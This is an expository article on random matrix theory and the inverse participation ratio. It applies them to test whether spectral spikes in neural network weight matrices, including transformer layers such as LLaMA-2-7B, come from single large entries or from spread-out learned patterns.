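# Using eigenvector localization to test whether spectral spikes come from single entries

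## What a spectral spike is and why its source matters

A neural network does most of its computing by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices, which start out random, so a trained matrix contains what the network has learned mixed with remnants of the random start. One way to look for the learned part is to compare the trained matrix with a purely random one. Random matrix theory predicts how strong the component patterns of a large random matrix can be. A trained matrix often has a few patterns that are much stronger than this prediction, and researchers call them spikes.

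A spike can come from something the network learned or from a single unusually large weight, and the spike's size alone doesn't distinguish the two. Eigenvector localization tests for the difference by identifying which rows and columns of the matrix the pattern occupies, and whether they are few or many.

### Singular values and the noise bulk

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix W, with n rows and m columns, into a sum of simple patterns:

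W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u, called a left singular vector, is a list of n numbers, one per row of the matrix, and each v, called a right singular vector, is a list of m numbers, one per column. Their product uvᵀ is an n by m grid whose entry at row a and column b is u_a times v_b. Every row of that grid is a multiple of v, which is what "rank one" means. All the vectors have length one (their squared entries add up to 1), so the strength of each pattern is given by the number s in front of it, called the singular value. When the network multiplies W by an input, v determines how much of the input the pattern picks up, s scales that amount, and u determines where it goes in the output. The right singular vectors are also the eigenvectors of WᵀW, with eigenvalues s², which is why the test's name includes the word "eigenvector".

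Now suppose that the entries of W are independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, from a light-tailed distribution such as the Gaussian, where extreme values practically never occur. (Heavy-tailed entries break the rule that follows.) For large matrices the singular values then fill a definite range, the noise bulk, whose shape the Marchenko-Pastur law describes. Its upper edge lies at

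σ(√n + √m).

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with σ = 1, that is about 63.

Different sources write this edge in different forms. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, write it as σ√n(1 + √(m/n)), which is identical. The lecture notes of Baron (2026), *Random matrix theory*, give the edge for squared singular values divided by one of the matrix dimensions. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, leave out the factor √n, which is correct only if σ already includes it. Combining a formula from one paper with a σ from another can put the edge off by a factor of 30 in a matrix of this size.

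The edge is sharp only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix of pure noise, the largest singular value fluctuates slightly around the edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, put this fluctuation at about 0.02 or less for the layers they studied, compared with an edge of order one. So from here on, a spike means a singular value *clearly* above the upper edge of the noise bulk.

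Thamm and colleagues give a clear example from a small image classifier. Before training, the singular values of one 512 by 512 layer matched the Marchenko-Pastur law. After training, most still followed a slightly modified version of the law, but there were also some larger singular values that were absent at random initialization.

### A few entries or a spread-out pattern

Here are two very small matrices.

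```
A:  0  0  0  0        B:  1  1  1  1
    0  0  4  0            1  1  1  1
    0  0  0  0            1  1  1  1
    0  0  0  0            1  1  1  1
```

A and B each have exactly one nonzero singular value, 4, so their singular values don't distinguish them, but their singular vectors do. For A, the vectors are (0, 1, 0, 0) over the rows and (0, 0, 1, 0) over the columns, which locate the one large entry at row 2, column 3. For B, both vectors are (½, ½, ½, ½).

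The same thing happens at a realistic size with noise, as in the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix, whose edge is at 63. Setting one entry to 100 makes it stick out of the histogram of weights by a hundred standard deviations. Adding 0.1 to all million entries shifts each by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which no one would notice by looking at individual weights, but the shift is a rank-one pattern of strength 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Either change gives the matrix a top singular value of about 110, because the noise adds a little. Much weaker changes of either kind would disappear into the bulk, because a pattern produces a spike only if its strength exceeds the detachment threshold.

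Most work on trained networks starts from a model that does not make this distinction. Martin and Mahoney write a weight matrix as random noise plus a "signal". Nishikawa and colleagues do the same, treating singular values inside the bulk as noise and those outside it as components of the signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) also supposes that the signal has low rank, meaning that it can be built from a few patterns, but describes this as a modelling device and not a claim about real trained networks. This is a reasonable working assumption, but matrix A has low rank too. A single large weight fits the model perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that many weights form a shared pattern.

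Spikes can also appear when a network's performance is getting worse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks in which training drives a few weights to abnormal magnitudes. Each of these weights acts as a rank-one addition to the matrix, and singular values appear above the bulk just as test accuracy drops catastrophically. The spikes can remain even after all the entries are randomly shuffled, which destroys the correlations between weights and preserves only their sizes. Someone who counted spikes as a measure of learning would mistake this collapse for improvement.

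The source also determines how researchers can use the singular vectors. If a spike comes from a spread-out pattern, u and v describe an input direction that the layer responds to and an output direction that it produces, which researchers can try to interpret. If it comes from one weight, u and v mostly identify that weight's row and column.

### The inverse participation ratio

To run a test, one needs a number for how concentrated a vector is. The usual choice is the inverse participation ratio, or IPR. For a vector v of length one with n coordinates it is the sum of their fourth powers:

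IPR(v) = v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₙ⁴

| Vector | IPR | Value for n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| All mass on one coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| k equal coordinates, the rest zero | 1/k | 0.1 for k = 10 |
| All n coordinates equal | 1/n | 0.00024 |
| Random direction | about 3/n | 0.00073 |

The first three rows follow from the definition. If k coordinates are equal, each has the square 1/k, so their fourth powers are 1/k² and add up to 1/k. For the last row, Thamm and colleagues note that the coordinates of a random unit vector behave like Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1/√n. The average fourth power of a Gaussian is three times the square of its variance, here 3/n², and n such terms add up to 3/n. A random vector has a somewhat higher value than a perfectly even one because some of its coordinates are larger than others by chance.

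A vector is localized when its squared mass is concentrated on a few coordinates, and spread out when most of them share it. One divided by the IPR is a rough count of the coordinates that matter. For example, a vector with half its squared mass on one coordinate and the other half scattered thinly over thousands has an IPR of just over 0.25, about the same as a vector with four equal nonzero coordinates, so it helps to look at the largest coordinates as well as the count.

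The IPR comes from the physics of electrons in disordered materials. As Baron explains, the physicist Philip Anderson showed that enough randomness in a material can trap electrons around individual impurities, so that no current flows. The squared coordinates of an eigenvector give the probability of finding the electron at each site. As the sample grows, the IPR shrinks towards zero if the electron spreads over the whole sample, as it does in a conducting state, but stays at a fixed value if the electron is trapped. Baron also analyzes a case very close to the one here, a matrix with random diagonal entries. A single atypically large diagonal entry pushes an eigenvalue out of the bulk, and the matching eigenvector concentrates around that site.

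Researchers have used the IPR on neural networks before, but often to answer a different question. Thamm and colleagues found raised IPRs for the singular vectors with the largest singular values and took them as a sign of learned information, since a random vector would score about 3/n. This comparison can show that a vector isn't random, but not whether it reflects a pattern over 50 neurons or a single outsized weight. Telling those apart requires checking how far above 3/n the value lies and, ideally, which coordinates are responsible.

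### The parts of a transformer

Much of the later evidence concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers and passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta.

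Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. In the attention part, the query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V) "read from" the residual stream (take it as input), and the output matrix (O) "writes to" it (adds a result back). In Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, the MLP has a gate matrix and an up matrix that read from the stream and a down matrix that writes to it. With the usual layout, the columns of a reading matrix and the rows of a writing matrix correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, so the right singular vectors of Q and the left singular vectors of O refer to the same 4,096 coordinates.

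Some coordinates of the residual stream are outlier dimensions, meaning that their weights or activations are persistently far larger than those of the other coordinates. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) look for them in the attention weights. They flag a row or column whose norm is more than four standard deviations above the average, and call the coordinate persistent if this happens in at least three layers.

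A massive activation is a single value in the stream, at a fixed coordinate and a particular token, that is hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of up to about 2,600 in LLaMA-2-7B, where the median is 0.2.

A super weight is a single weight whose removal badly damages a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one entry of an early down matrix in Llama-7B to zero, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger, raised it only to 6.1, so size alone is a poor guide to which weights are super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse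 in five models at the coordinates Yu and colleagues had listed, but removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

The three phenomena can occur at the same coordinate. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 2533 is a persistent outlier dimension in the attention weights, carries massive activations, and is the row that contains the model's super weight.

Super weights also show why damage from removing spikes is not enough evidence that they are learned structure. Dewage and colleagues class every singular value above their estimate of the edge as signal, with the caveat that the threshold is approximate. When they removed all 112,458 of these values from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.814 to 0.256, where guessing gives 0.25. The model clearly needs the top of its spectrum, but Llama-7B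 also needs one particular weight, so the damage does not show whether a spike comes from one entry or many.

Another problem with that experiment is that 112,458 is about a third of all the singular values in those matrices, probably because the noise estimate is too low. Dewage and colleagues derive σ from the median singular value by a rule that, for a square matrix of pure noise, gives about a third of the true variance. With the standard edge formula, nearly a third of the singular values of pure noise would then count as signal. In LLaMA-2-7B they find an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of a query matrix, but by the same calculation a random matrix of that size would have roughly 1,300. Most of the singular values they removed were therefore probably not spikes in the sense used here.

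## What one large entry, one large row or a spread-out pattern does to singular vectors

Knowing what one large weight does to a matrix that is otherwise pure noise makes it easier to recognize a spike that comes from a single weight. *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices* (Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, 2006) derives this effect for symmetric matrices. With small changes, the same formulas cover rectangular weight matrices and patterns of other shapes.

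### One planted entry in a symmetric matrix

Let M be a symmetric N by N matrix whose entries are noise with mean zero and variance 1/N, independent apart from the symmetry. For large N, its eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2 and follow the Wigner semicircle law, the symmetric counterpart of the Marchenko-Pastur law. Suppose we add a number S to the entry in row α and column β, for two different positions α and β, and also to the entry in row β and column α so that the matrix stays symmetric. The noise entries have standard deviation 1/√N, so for N = 1,000, S = 1 is about 32 standard deviations.

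An eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ has to satisfy one equation for each row. Leaving out negligible terms, the equation for row α is

λv_α = Sv_β + (the sum of M_αj v_j over all other j).

Biroli and colleagues look for a solution in which v_α and v_β both equal v\*, which stays sizeable as the matrix grows, while every other coordinate is about 1/√N.

The sum has about N terms of size 1/N. Terms with random signs would nearly cancel, but these don't because the other coordinates depend on v\*. The equation for row j contains the term M_jα v\*, so v_j has a part proportional to M_jα. Since M_αj = M_jα, multiplying that part by M_αj gives a square, which is never negative. About N squares of size 1/N add up to a total of order one. If we call this total Kv\*, the equation for row α becomes λ = S + K.

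The value of K depends on how strongly the rest of the matrix responds, which is an average over its eigenvalues η:

K = average of 1/(λ − η) = (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2.

Substituting λ = S + K and squaring to remove the root leaves KS = 1, so K = 1/S. Since the root is positive, 2K must also be smaller than λ, which for positive S means that 1/S is smaller than S. The solution therefore exists only for S above 1. (Negative values work the same way, with |S| in place of S.)

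So an added entry with |S| below 1 leaves the top eigenvalue at 2, the edge of the noise. Above 1, a new eigenvalue appears at

λ = |S| + 1/|S|.

The detachment threshold for this matrix is 1. A mirror-image eigenvalue appears at −|S| − 1/|S|, with the relative sign of v_α and v_β reversed.

The eigenvector follows from the requirement that its squared coordinates add up to 1. The two special sites hold 2v\*² between them, and the same kind of average as before gives 2v\*²/(S² − 1) for all the others together. Setting the total to 1 gives

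v\*² = (1 − 1/S²)/2, and IPR = 2v\*⁴ = (1 − 1/S²)²/2.

At S = 1.1 the eigenvalue is 2.009, barely outside the bulk. Each of the two sites holds 9 percent of the squared mass, and the IPR is 0.015. At S = 2 the eigenvalue is 2.5, each site holds 37.5 percent, and the IPR is 0.28. For very large S the IPR approaches 0.5 rather than 1, because the symmetry splits the vector equally between α and β.

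This is a physicist's argument, which assumes a form for the solution and then checks that it is consistent. Biroli and colleagues also tested it on simulated matrices of size 1,000 and 2,000, in which the largest entry arose by chance from a heavy-tailed distribution, a case with its own complications. The IPR of the top eigenvector followed the formula as the largest entry varied.

### Other patterns of the same strength

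Suppose we add the same small amount S/N to every entry of the matrix instead of planting one large entry. This is a rank-one pattern of strength S, spread evenly over all N coordinates. Baron sets this case as an exercise, and the answer is a spike at S + 1/S, the same position as with the planted entry. The squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the pattern's direction (the square of their inner product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular) is 1 − 1/S². This equals 2v\*², the total held by the two sites of the planted entry.

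Gaussian noise has no preferred directions, so rotating the coordinates gives another noise matrix with the same distribution. Rotating also leaves all eigenvalues unchanged. A suitable rotation turns one large diagonal entry into the even pattern over the whole matrix, so the two patterns must produce spikes with the same distribution. The rotation does change the IPR, which depends on the coordinates, and this becomes important in transformers.

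Non-Gaussian noise lacks this symmetry, but the conclusion still holds for large matrices. In *The largest eigenvalues of finite rank deformation of large Wigner matrices*, Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral (2007) proved that the limiting position of each spike depends only on the eigenvalues of the added pattern and the variance of the noise. Their proof covers any fixed number of patterns and a broad class of light-tailed, symmetric noise distributions.

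The position of a spike therefore depends on the strength of the added pattern but not on its shape, which is visible only in the vectors. Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues (2014), in *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices*, describe the eigenvector of a spike as lying on a cone around the planted direction. Its angle to that direction is nearly fixed, and its component in any given perpendicular direction is as tiny as a random vector's. This holds as long as the spike is well separated from the bulk and from other spikes.

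This picture gives a formula for the IPR of a spike's vector, whatever the pattern. Let a be the squared overlap. The vector then consists of the pattern's direction, with squared mass a, and a random remainder, with squared mass 1 − a. Working out the average fourth powers for a vector of length n gives

IPR ≈ a² × (IPR of the pattern) + (1 − a²) × 3/n.

The measured IPR is a weighted average of the pattern's IPR, with weight a², and the IPR of a random vector. For a single coordinate, the first term is a² and the second hardly matters. For a spread-out pattern, both terms are tiny.

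### Rectangular weight matrices

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric, and most aren't square. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) derives the corresponding results for such matrices. The paper sets the noise variance to 1/m, but the formulas below allow any standard deviation σ, which makes them easier to apply to an actual weight matrix.

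Take an n by m matrix of noise and add a rank-one pattern suvᵀ, where u and v have length one and s is the pattern's strength. A spike appears if

s > σ(nm)^(1/4).

This is the detachment threshold. Above it, the spike lies at

√((s² + σ²n)(s² + σ²m)) / s,

and the squared overlaps of the matrix's top singular vectors with u and v are

left: a_L = (s⁴ − σ⁴nm) / (s²(s² + σ²n)),

right: a_R = (s⁴ − σ⁴nm) / (s²(s² + σ²m)).

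Both overlaps are zero at the threshold and approach 1 as s grows. They differ only in the last factor, so the vector on the shorter side of the matrix aligns better with the pattern. At the threshold, the position formula gives σ(√n + √m), the edge of the noise bulk.

For the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the threshold is about 32. The position formula confirms that the single large entry and the small shift of all entries each produce a spike at 110. Both squared overlaps are 0.9, so the singular vectors have an IPR of about 0.81 for the large entry and about 0.0014 for the shift.

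These formulas do not automatically apply to a planted entry, because the general theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assumes that the pattern's directions are random, and a planted entry's directions are fixed. They note that the theorem also holds for a fixed pattern if rotating the noise's rows and columns leaves its distribution unchanged, as it does for Gaussian noise. In *High dimensional deformed rectangular matrices with applications in matrix denoising*, Ding (2017) proved the same formulas for any fixed pattern and for independent noise entries of any distribution with bounded moments, which rules out heavy tails.

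### A worked example

Let n = 4,096 and m = 11,008, the shape of a down matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, with one row for each coordinate of the residual stream. Let σ = 0.02, a round number chosen for illustration. The edge of the noise bulk is at 0.02 × (64 + 104.9) = 3.38. The threshold for a pattern to produce a spike is 0.02 × 81.9 = 1.64, so a pattern half as strong as the edge can still produce one, because the noise adds to it.

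The strength of a rank-one pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the more entries share the pattern, the less each has to add to its weight. A single entry must add 82σ to reach a strength of 82σ. Each entry needs to add only 0.78σ if the pattern is spread evenly over a row of 11,008 entries, and only 0.012σ if it is spread evenly over all 45 million entries.

The table gives these thresholds and then compares four patterns of strength 150σ, or 3.0. All four produce a spike at 3.98, with squared overlaps of 0.77 for the left singular vector and 0.61 for the right. The IPRs follow from the formula above, assuming that the values of a pattern covering many coordinates vary like Gaussian draws.

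| Added pattern | Extra per entry at the threshold | Extra per entry at strength 150σ | Left IPR | Right IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 82σ | 150σ | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| One row | 0.78σ | 1.43σ | 0.59 | 0.0003 |
| One column | 1.28σ | 2.34σ | 0.0007 | 0.37 |
| Whole matrix | 0.012σ | 0.022σ | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

The small values, 0.0007 and 0.0003, are the random levels for the left and right IPR. A single entry raises the left IPR to about 800 times its random level and the right IPR to about 1,400 times, while a spread-out pattern of the same strength doesn't raise either.

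The extras in the last row of the table must form a rank-one pattern. Adding independent random amounts of 0.012σ to all the entries would only make the noise very slightly stronger.

A matrix can have extreme entries even if its spectrum has no spikes. An entry of 20σ is far below the 82σ threshold, so it leaves no spike. It would still stand out in a histogram of the weights, because the largest of 45 million Gaussian entries is typically a little under 6σ.

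In *Optimality and sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) studied the more general question of whether any statistical test can detect a pattern too weak to produce a spike. For symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise, they showed that no test can do so reliably if every coordinate of the pattern's direction is plus or minus 1/√n, with random signs. If most coordinates are zero, the answer depends on how many are zero, and in some cases other tests can detect patterns that tests based on the spectrum miss. A single large entry is the extreme case, and looking at the weights one by one is enough to detect it.

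### Random fluctuations do depend on the shape

The formulas give the spike's position in the limit of large matrices. In a finite matrix, the spike varies randomly around the predicted value, and the shape of the pattern does affect this variation.

Capitaine and colleagues (2007) studied a symmetric matrix with one large diagonal entry. They found that the spike's fluctuation, after rescaling, has the distribution of a single noise entry plus an independent Gaussian. The single noise entry appears because the noise at the planted position adds directly to the pattern's strength. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the fluctuation isn't either. When the pattern is spread over the whole matrix, the spike's position instead depends on a weighted average of very many noise entries, which is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the entries. Féral and Péché (2008) proved this for complex matrices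 in *The largest eigenvalue of rank one deformation of large Wigner matrices*.

*Central limit theorems for eigenvalues of deformations of Wigner matrices* (Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral, 2009), a later paper by the first group, locates the boundary between these cases. When a spike comes from a single rank-one pattern, its fluctuations have the universal Gaussian form if and only if the largest coordinate of the pattern's direction shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. The proof covers patterns that occupy far fewer than √N coordinates. A direction with a few large coordinates and many small ones gives a mixture.

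Overlaps in rectangular matrices behave similarly. Bao, Ding and Wang (2018), in *Singular vector and singular subspace distribution for the matrix denoising model*, showed that the squared overlap has Gaussian fluctuations if at least one of u and v is spread out, so one large row or column produces Gaussian fluctuations, as a spread-out pattern does. For a single large entry, the fluctuation again contains the noise value at that position. Their variance formula includes the IPR multiplied by the fourth cumulant of the noise, which measures how far the noise's tails differ from Gaussian ones.

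In principle, then, the singular values carry some information about shape, but it is very hard to use because a trained matrix gives only one value for each spike, not a distribution of values. The effect is also small. In the worked example, a noise value of one σ under the planted entry moves the spike by about 0.69σ, or 0.014, while the spike stands 0.60 above the edge. If the noise is exactly Gaussian, the rotation argument shows that shape has no effect on the distribution of the singular values.

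### Rows, columns and several large entries

A large row localizes only the left singular vector. The left vector shows which rows take part in the pattern, and here only one does. The right vector follows the extra values along that row, which can involve all 11,008 columns. A large column instead localizes only the right vector. The left IPR alone can't distinguish a large row from a single large entry, because it is 0.59 for both in the table.

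A small excess across a row is enough to produce a spike. If the extra values are independent of the noise, the two variances add, so an excess of 0.78σ per entry gives the row 1.61 times the variance of the others. Its standard deviation is only 27 percent higher. Baron's analysis of covariance matrices gives the same threshold by treating the rows as variables and the columns as samples, so a row with larger variance is a variable that fluctuates more than the rest. In this matrix, columns are shorter and need a larger excess, with a variance of 2.64 times the ordinary value.

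Large entries can also combine. Two entries of 60σ in different rows and different columns are separate patterns, each below the threshold, so neither produces a spike. If they are in the same row, they form a single rank-one pattern with a strength of 60σ × √2, or about 85σ, which is just above the threshold. The left vector then has extra weight on that row, and the right vector has extra weight split between the two columns.

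Small blocks produce intermediate localization. If the 100 entries where 10 rows and 10 columns cross are each raised by 15σ, the strength is again 150σ and the spike again lies at 3.98. The left IPR is about 0.06 and the right IPR about 0.04, ten times lower than for a single entry but still far above the random level.

When two separate entries are nearly equal in size, each singular vector can mix them. For two patterns of the same strength, the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi determines only the plane that their directions span, so each singular vector can be any direction in that plane. Bloemendal and colleagues find that the vectors stop aligning with separate patterns once the random fluctuations of the two spikes overlap. In the worked example, entries of 150σ and 151σ would give spikes only 0.014 apart, about the size of the fluctuations. Each singular vector could then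 have weight on both entries, and its IPR could drop to half the value for one entry. Examining the two spikes together avoids mistaking this drop for a wider pattern.

### Close to the threshold

Even a single entry gives a mostly spread-out vector if it only just exceeds the threshold. The next table shows the effect of increasing one planted entry in the same 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, where the edge is at 3.378.

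| Size of the entry | Spike | Squared mass on its row | Left IPR | Right IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80σ | none | almost none | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 85σ | 3.381 | 9% | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 90σ | 3.392 | 21% | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 100σ | 3.442 | 39% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 150σ | 3.980 | 77% | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 300σ | 6.499 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.79 |

At 85σ the predicted spike is only 0.002 above the edge, and the top singular value of pure noise at this size fluctuates by a few thousandths. So this entry produces no recognizable spike, although it is above the threshold. Ding's results show that the threshold is blurred in any finite matrix, over a range that shrinks only with the cube root of the matrix size. Here that scale is about 5σ, up to a constant factor, so the formulas are unreliable for entries between very roughly 77σ and 87σ.

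The entry of 90σ produces a visible spike, and the IPRs are about 60 times the random level, so the vectors are clearly unusual. But 1/IPR, a rough count of the coordinates that matter, comes to 23 rows and 56 columns, which suggests a modest shared pattern even though the spike comes from one weight. The count is too high because the random remainder of each vector holds most of the squared mass and lowers the IPR.

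There are two ways to correct for this. One is to look at the largest coordinates directly. In the left vector, one coordinate holds 21 percent of the squared mass and all the others hold well under 1 percent each, which looks nothing like a pattern shared by 23 rows. The other is to work back from the spike to the pattern's strength, as Ding does to estimate the original pattern. If the spike is at y, let q = y² − σ²(n + m). Then

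s² = (q + √(q² − 4σ⁴nm))/2.

For y = 3.98 this returns s = 3.0, the size of the planted entry. The overlap formulas then give a from s. Dividing the measured IPR by a² gives approximately the IPR of the pattern, provided it is well above the random level.

The second correction works poorly where it would help most. Near the threshold the spike's position hardly changes with s, so a small error in the position or in σ becomes a large error in the strength and the overlap. A spread-out vector next to the edge is thus weak evidence against a single large entry, while the same vector attached to a spike far outside the bulk is strong evidence. An entry of 300σ would put over 90 percent of the squared mass on one row, and no one could miss it. (The IPR also has a sampling error of its own, which a test on a single matrix has to take into account.)

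Whether alignment is lost gradually also depends on the shape of the noise bulk near its edge. Near the Marchenko-Pastur edge, the density of singular values falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge, so the overlap shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) considers noise whose density falls much faster near the edge. The overlap can then jump from zero to a positive value, so that even the weakest spike has a vector clearly aligned with its pattern. Since the bulk of a trained matrix follows the Marchenko-Pastur law only approximately, the predicted overlaps for spikes very close to the edge are at best a rough guide.

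## Matrices whose entries are heavy-tailed

The examples so far add a large entry to light-tailed noise. If the noise itself is heavy-tailed, very large entries occur by chance, and some are large enough to produce spikes. These spikes appear even when all the entries are independent, so they don't reflect correlation between weights. Shuffling the entries would move the large ones but leave much the same spikes.

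An entry x has a heavy tail with exponent μ if the probability of a large value falls as a power:

P(|x| > t) ≈ C/t^μ for large t.

With μ = 3, doubling t makes values larger than t 8 times rarer. For a Gaussian, values beyond 10 standard deviations are more than 10¹⁶ times rarer than values beyond 5. For a given μ, the amplitude C determines how common large values are. The variance is finite only if μ is above 2, and the average fourth power only if μ is above 4.

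### Why the boundary lies at μ = 4

In an n by m matrix of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the expected number of entries larger than t is nmC/t^μ. The largest entry is typically near (Cnm)^(1/μ), the value of t at which this number equals one. A single entry must exceed the detachment threshold, (nm)^(1/4), to produce a spike. In a large enough matrix, the largest entry therefore exceeds the threshold if μ is below 4 and falls short of it if μ is above 4. Biroli and colleagues gave this argument for both symmetric and rectangular matrices.

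Setting t equal to the threshold gives the expected number of entries that are large enough to produce a spike:

C(nm)^(1 − μ/4).

The table shows this for the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix from the previous section, whose threshold is 82. The second column leaves out the amplitude. The remaining columns assume entries from Student's t, a common heavy-tailed distribution, rescaled to standard deviation 1.

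| μ | (nm)^(1/μ) | Typical largest entry | Expected entries above 82 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 31 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 34 | 47 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 4 | 82 | 91 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 356 | 267 | 35 | nearly 100% |

With μ = 3, an entry of 267 would produce a spike at 295, far above the edge at 169. The spike's left and right singular vectors would have IPRs of about 0.88 and 0.74, so the test would easily trace it to a single entry.

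### Theorems on the largest eigenvalues

Soshnikov (2004) proved the first general result, for symmetric matrices with μ below 2, in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices*. For any fixed k, the k largest eigenvalues have the same joint distribution in the limit as the absolute values of the k largest entries. These eigenvalues follow Poisson statistics, so the numbers of eigenvalues in separate ranges are independent, whereas neighbouring eigenvalues of Gaussian matrices repel each other.

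The proof bounds the top eigenvalue from below and above. A vector with equal weight on the row and column indices of the largest entry shows that the top eigenvalue is at least about as large as that entry. The eigenvalue also can't exceed the largest row sum of absolute values. When μ is below 2, the largest entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the others in its row, so the two bounds nearly coincide.

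When the tail exponent μ is above 2, the bound based on absolute row sums is too weak, because the ordinary entries of a row add up to about n in absolute value, while the largest entry of the matrix is only about n^(2/μ). *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of heavy tailed random matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) separates the large entries from the rest and bounds the rest using traces of high powers of the matrix. This shows that the largest eigenvalues behave like the largest entries for all μ below 4. The paper also proves the same for the largest singular values of rectangular matrices whose dimensions grow in proportion.

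For μ between 2 and 4, the theorem requires entries with mean zero. A nonzero mean adds a spread-out rank-one pattern whose strength, in a square matrix, is proportional to n. For large n, this strength exceeds the largest entry, so the top singular vector is spread out even though the entries are heavy-tailed.

Benaych-Georges and Péché (2012) proved the matching result for eigenvectors in *Localization and delocalization for heavy tailed band matrices*. For a full symmetric matrix with μ below 4, each top eigenvector concentrates on the two coordinates of one large entry, with half of its squared mass on each, so its IPR approaches 0.5, as it does for a very large planted entry.

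When μ is above 4, the result on the eigenvectors is weaker. It rules out top eigenvectors with more than half of their mass on a small set of coordinates (at most about N^0.3 of them when μ = 5). This excludes localization on one or two coordinates but doesn't prove that the eigenvectors are as evenly spread as random vectors.

The results for eigenvalues above 4 are sharper. In Gaussian matrices, the Tracy-Widom distribution describes how the top eigenvalue varies around the edge. Lee and Yin (2012), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Edge Universality of Wigner matrices*, proved that a symmetric matrix has the same behaviour if and only if

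t⁴P(|x| > t) → 0 as t grows.

With the noise scaled so that the threshold is 1, this condition makes the probability that some entry exceeds 1 go to zero as the matrix grows. If the condition fails, the probability that the top eigenvalue is at least 3 does not go to zero, even though the edge is at 2. Ding and Yang (2016) proved the same criterion for rectangular matrices in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*.

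The criterion is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. Ding and Yang give an entry distribution whose tail probability falls as 1/(t⁴ log t), so its fourth moment is infinite, but the top eigenvalue still has Tracy-Widom fluctuations. In an infinite sequence of growing matrices, some would still have a top eigenvalue far from the edge, but these would become increasingly rare.

At μ = 4, the number of entries above the threshold neither vanishes nor grows. Biroli and colleagues predicted that the top eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix would be S + 1/S if the largest absolute entry S exceeds 1, and 2 otherwise, with probabilities that depend on the amplitude. Diaconu proved this prediction in *More Limiting Distributions for Eigenvalues of Wigner Matrices* (2022). In *Deformed Fréchet law for Wigner and sample covariance matrices* (2024), Han extended it to several top eigenvalues at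 once and proved that the eigenvectors of the spikes are localized on two coordinates. Earlier work had shown that eigenvectors inside the bulk are spread out. Han's result for rectangular matrices covers the largest singular value but not the singular vectors.

The boundary moves up if most entries are zero, so large entries can dominate in a sparse matrix even when the same tail would be harmless in a full one. If each row of an N by N matrix has about N^κ nonzero entries, the noise bulk has a width of about N^(κ/2) and the largest entry is about N^((1+κ)/μ). Setting these equal gives a boundary at μ = 2(1 + 1/κ), which is 4 for a full matrix and 6 for κ = 1/2. Benaych-Georges and Péché proved this for symmetric matrices, and *Extreme eigenvalues of sparse, heavy tailed random matrices* (2015) has the corresponding result for rectangular ones.

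### Finite matrices approach these limits slowly

Biroli and colleagues simulated symmetric matrices with μ = 5, for which the theorems predict ordinary edge behaviour in the limit. At N = 1,000, the probability that a matrix had an entry above the threshold was still 75.2 percent. The top eigenvalue's distribution had a power-law tail and was very different from Tracy-Widom. But when they kept only the matrices whose largest entry was below 0.95 times the threshold, the distribution agreed well with Tracy-Widom at N = 200, 500 and 1,000. This is good evidence that the few large entries caused the deviation.

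At μ = 5, the expected number of entries above the threshold falls only as 1/√N. At that rate, N would have to reach about 175,000 for the share of matrices with such an entry to fall from 75 percent to 10 percent. The 75 percent figure also depends heavily on the amplitude that Biroli and colleagues chose. With Student's t entries, which can have the same exponent, only about 8 percent of matrices with N = 1,000 would have an entry above the threshold. An estimate of μ is therefore not enough to predict whether a given matrix has spikes of this kind. Comparing its largest entries with the threshold is more direct.

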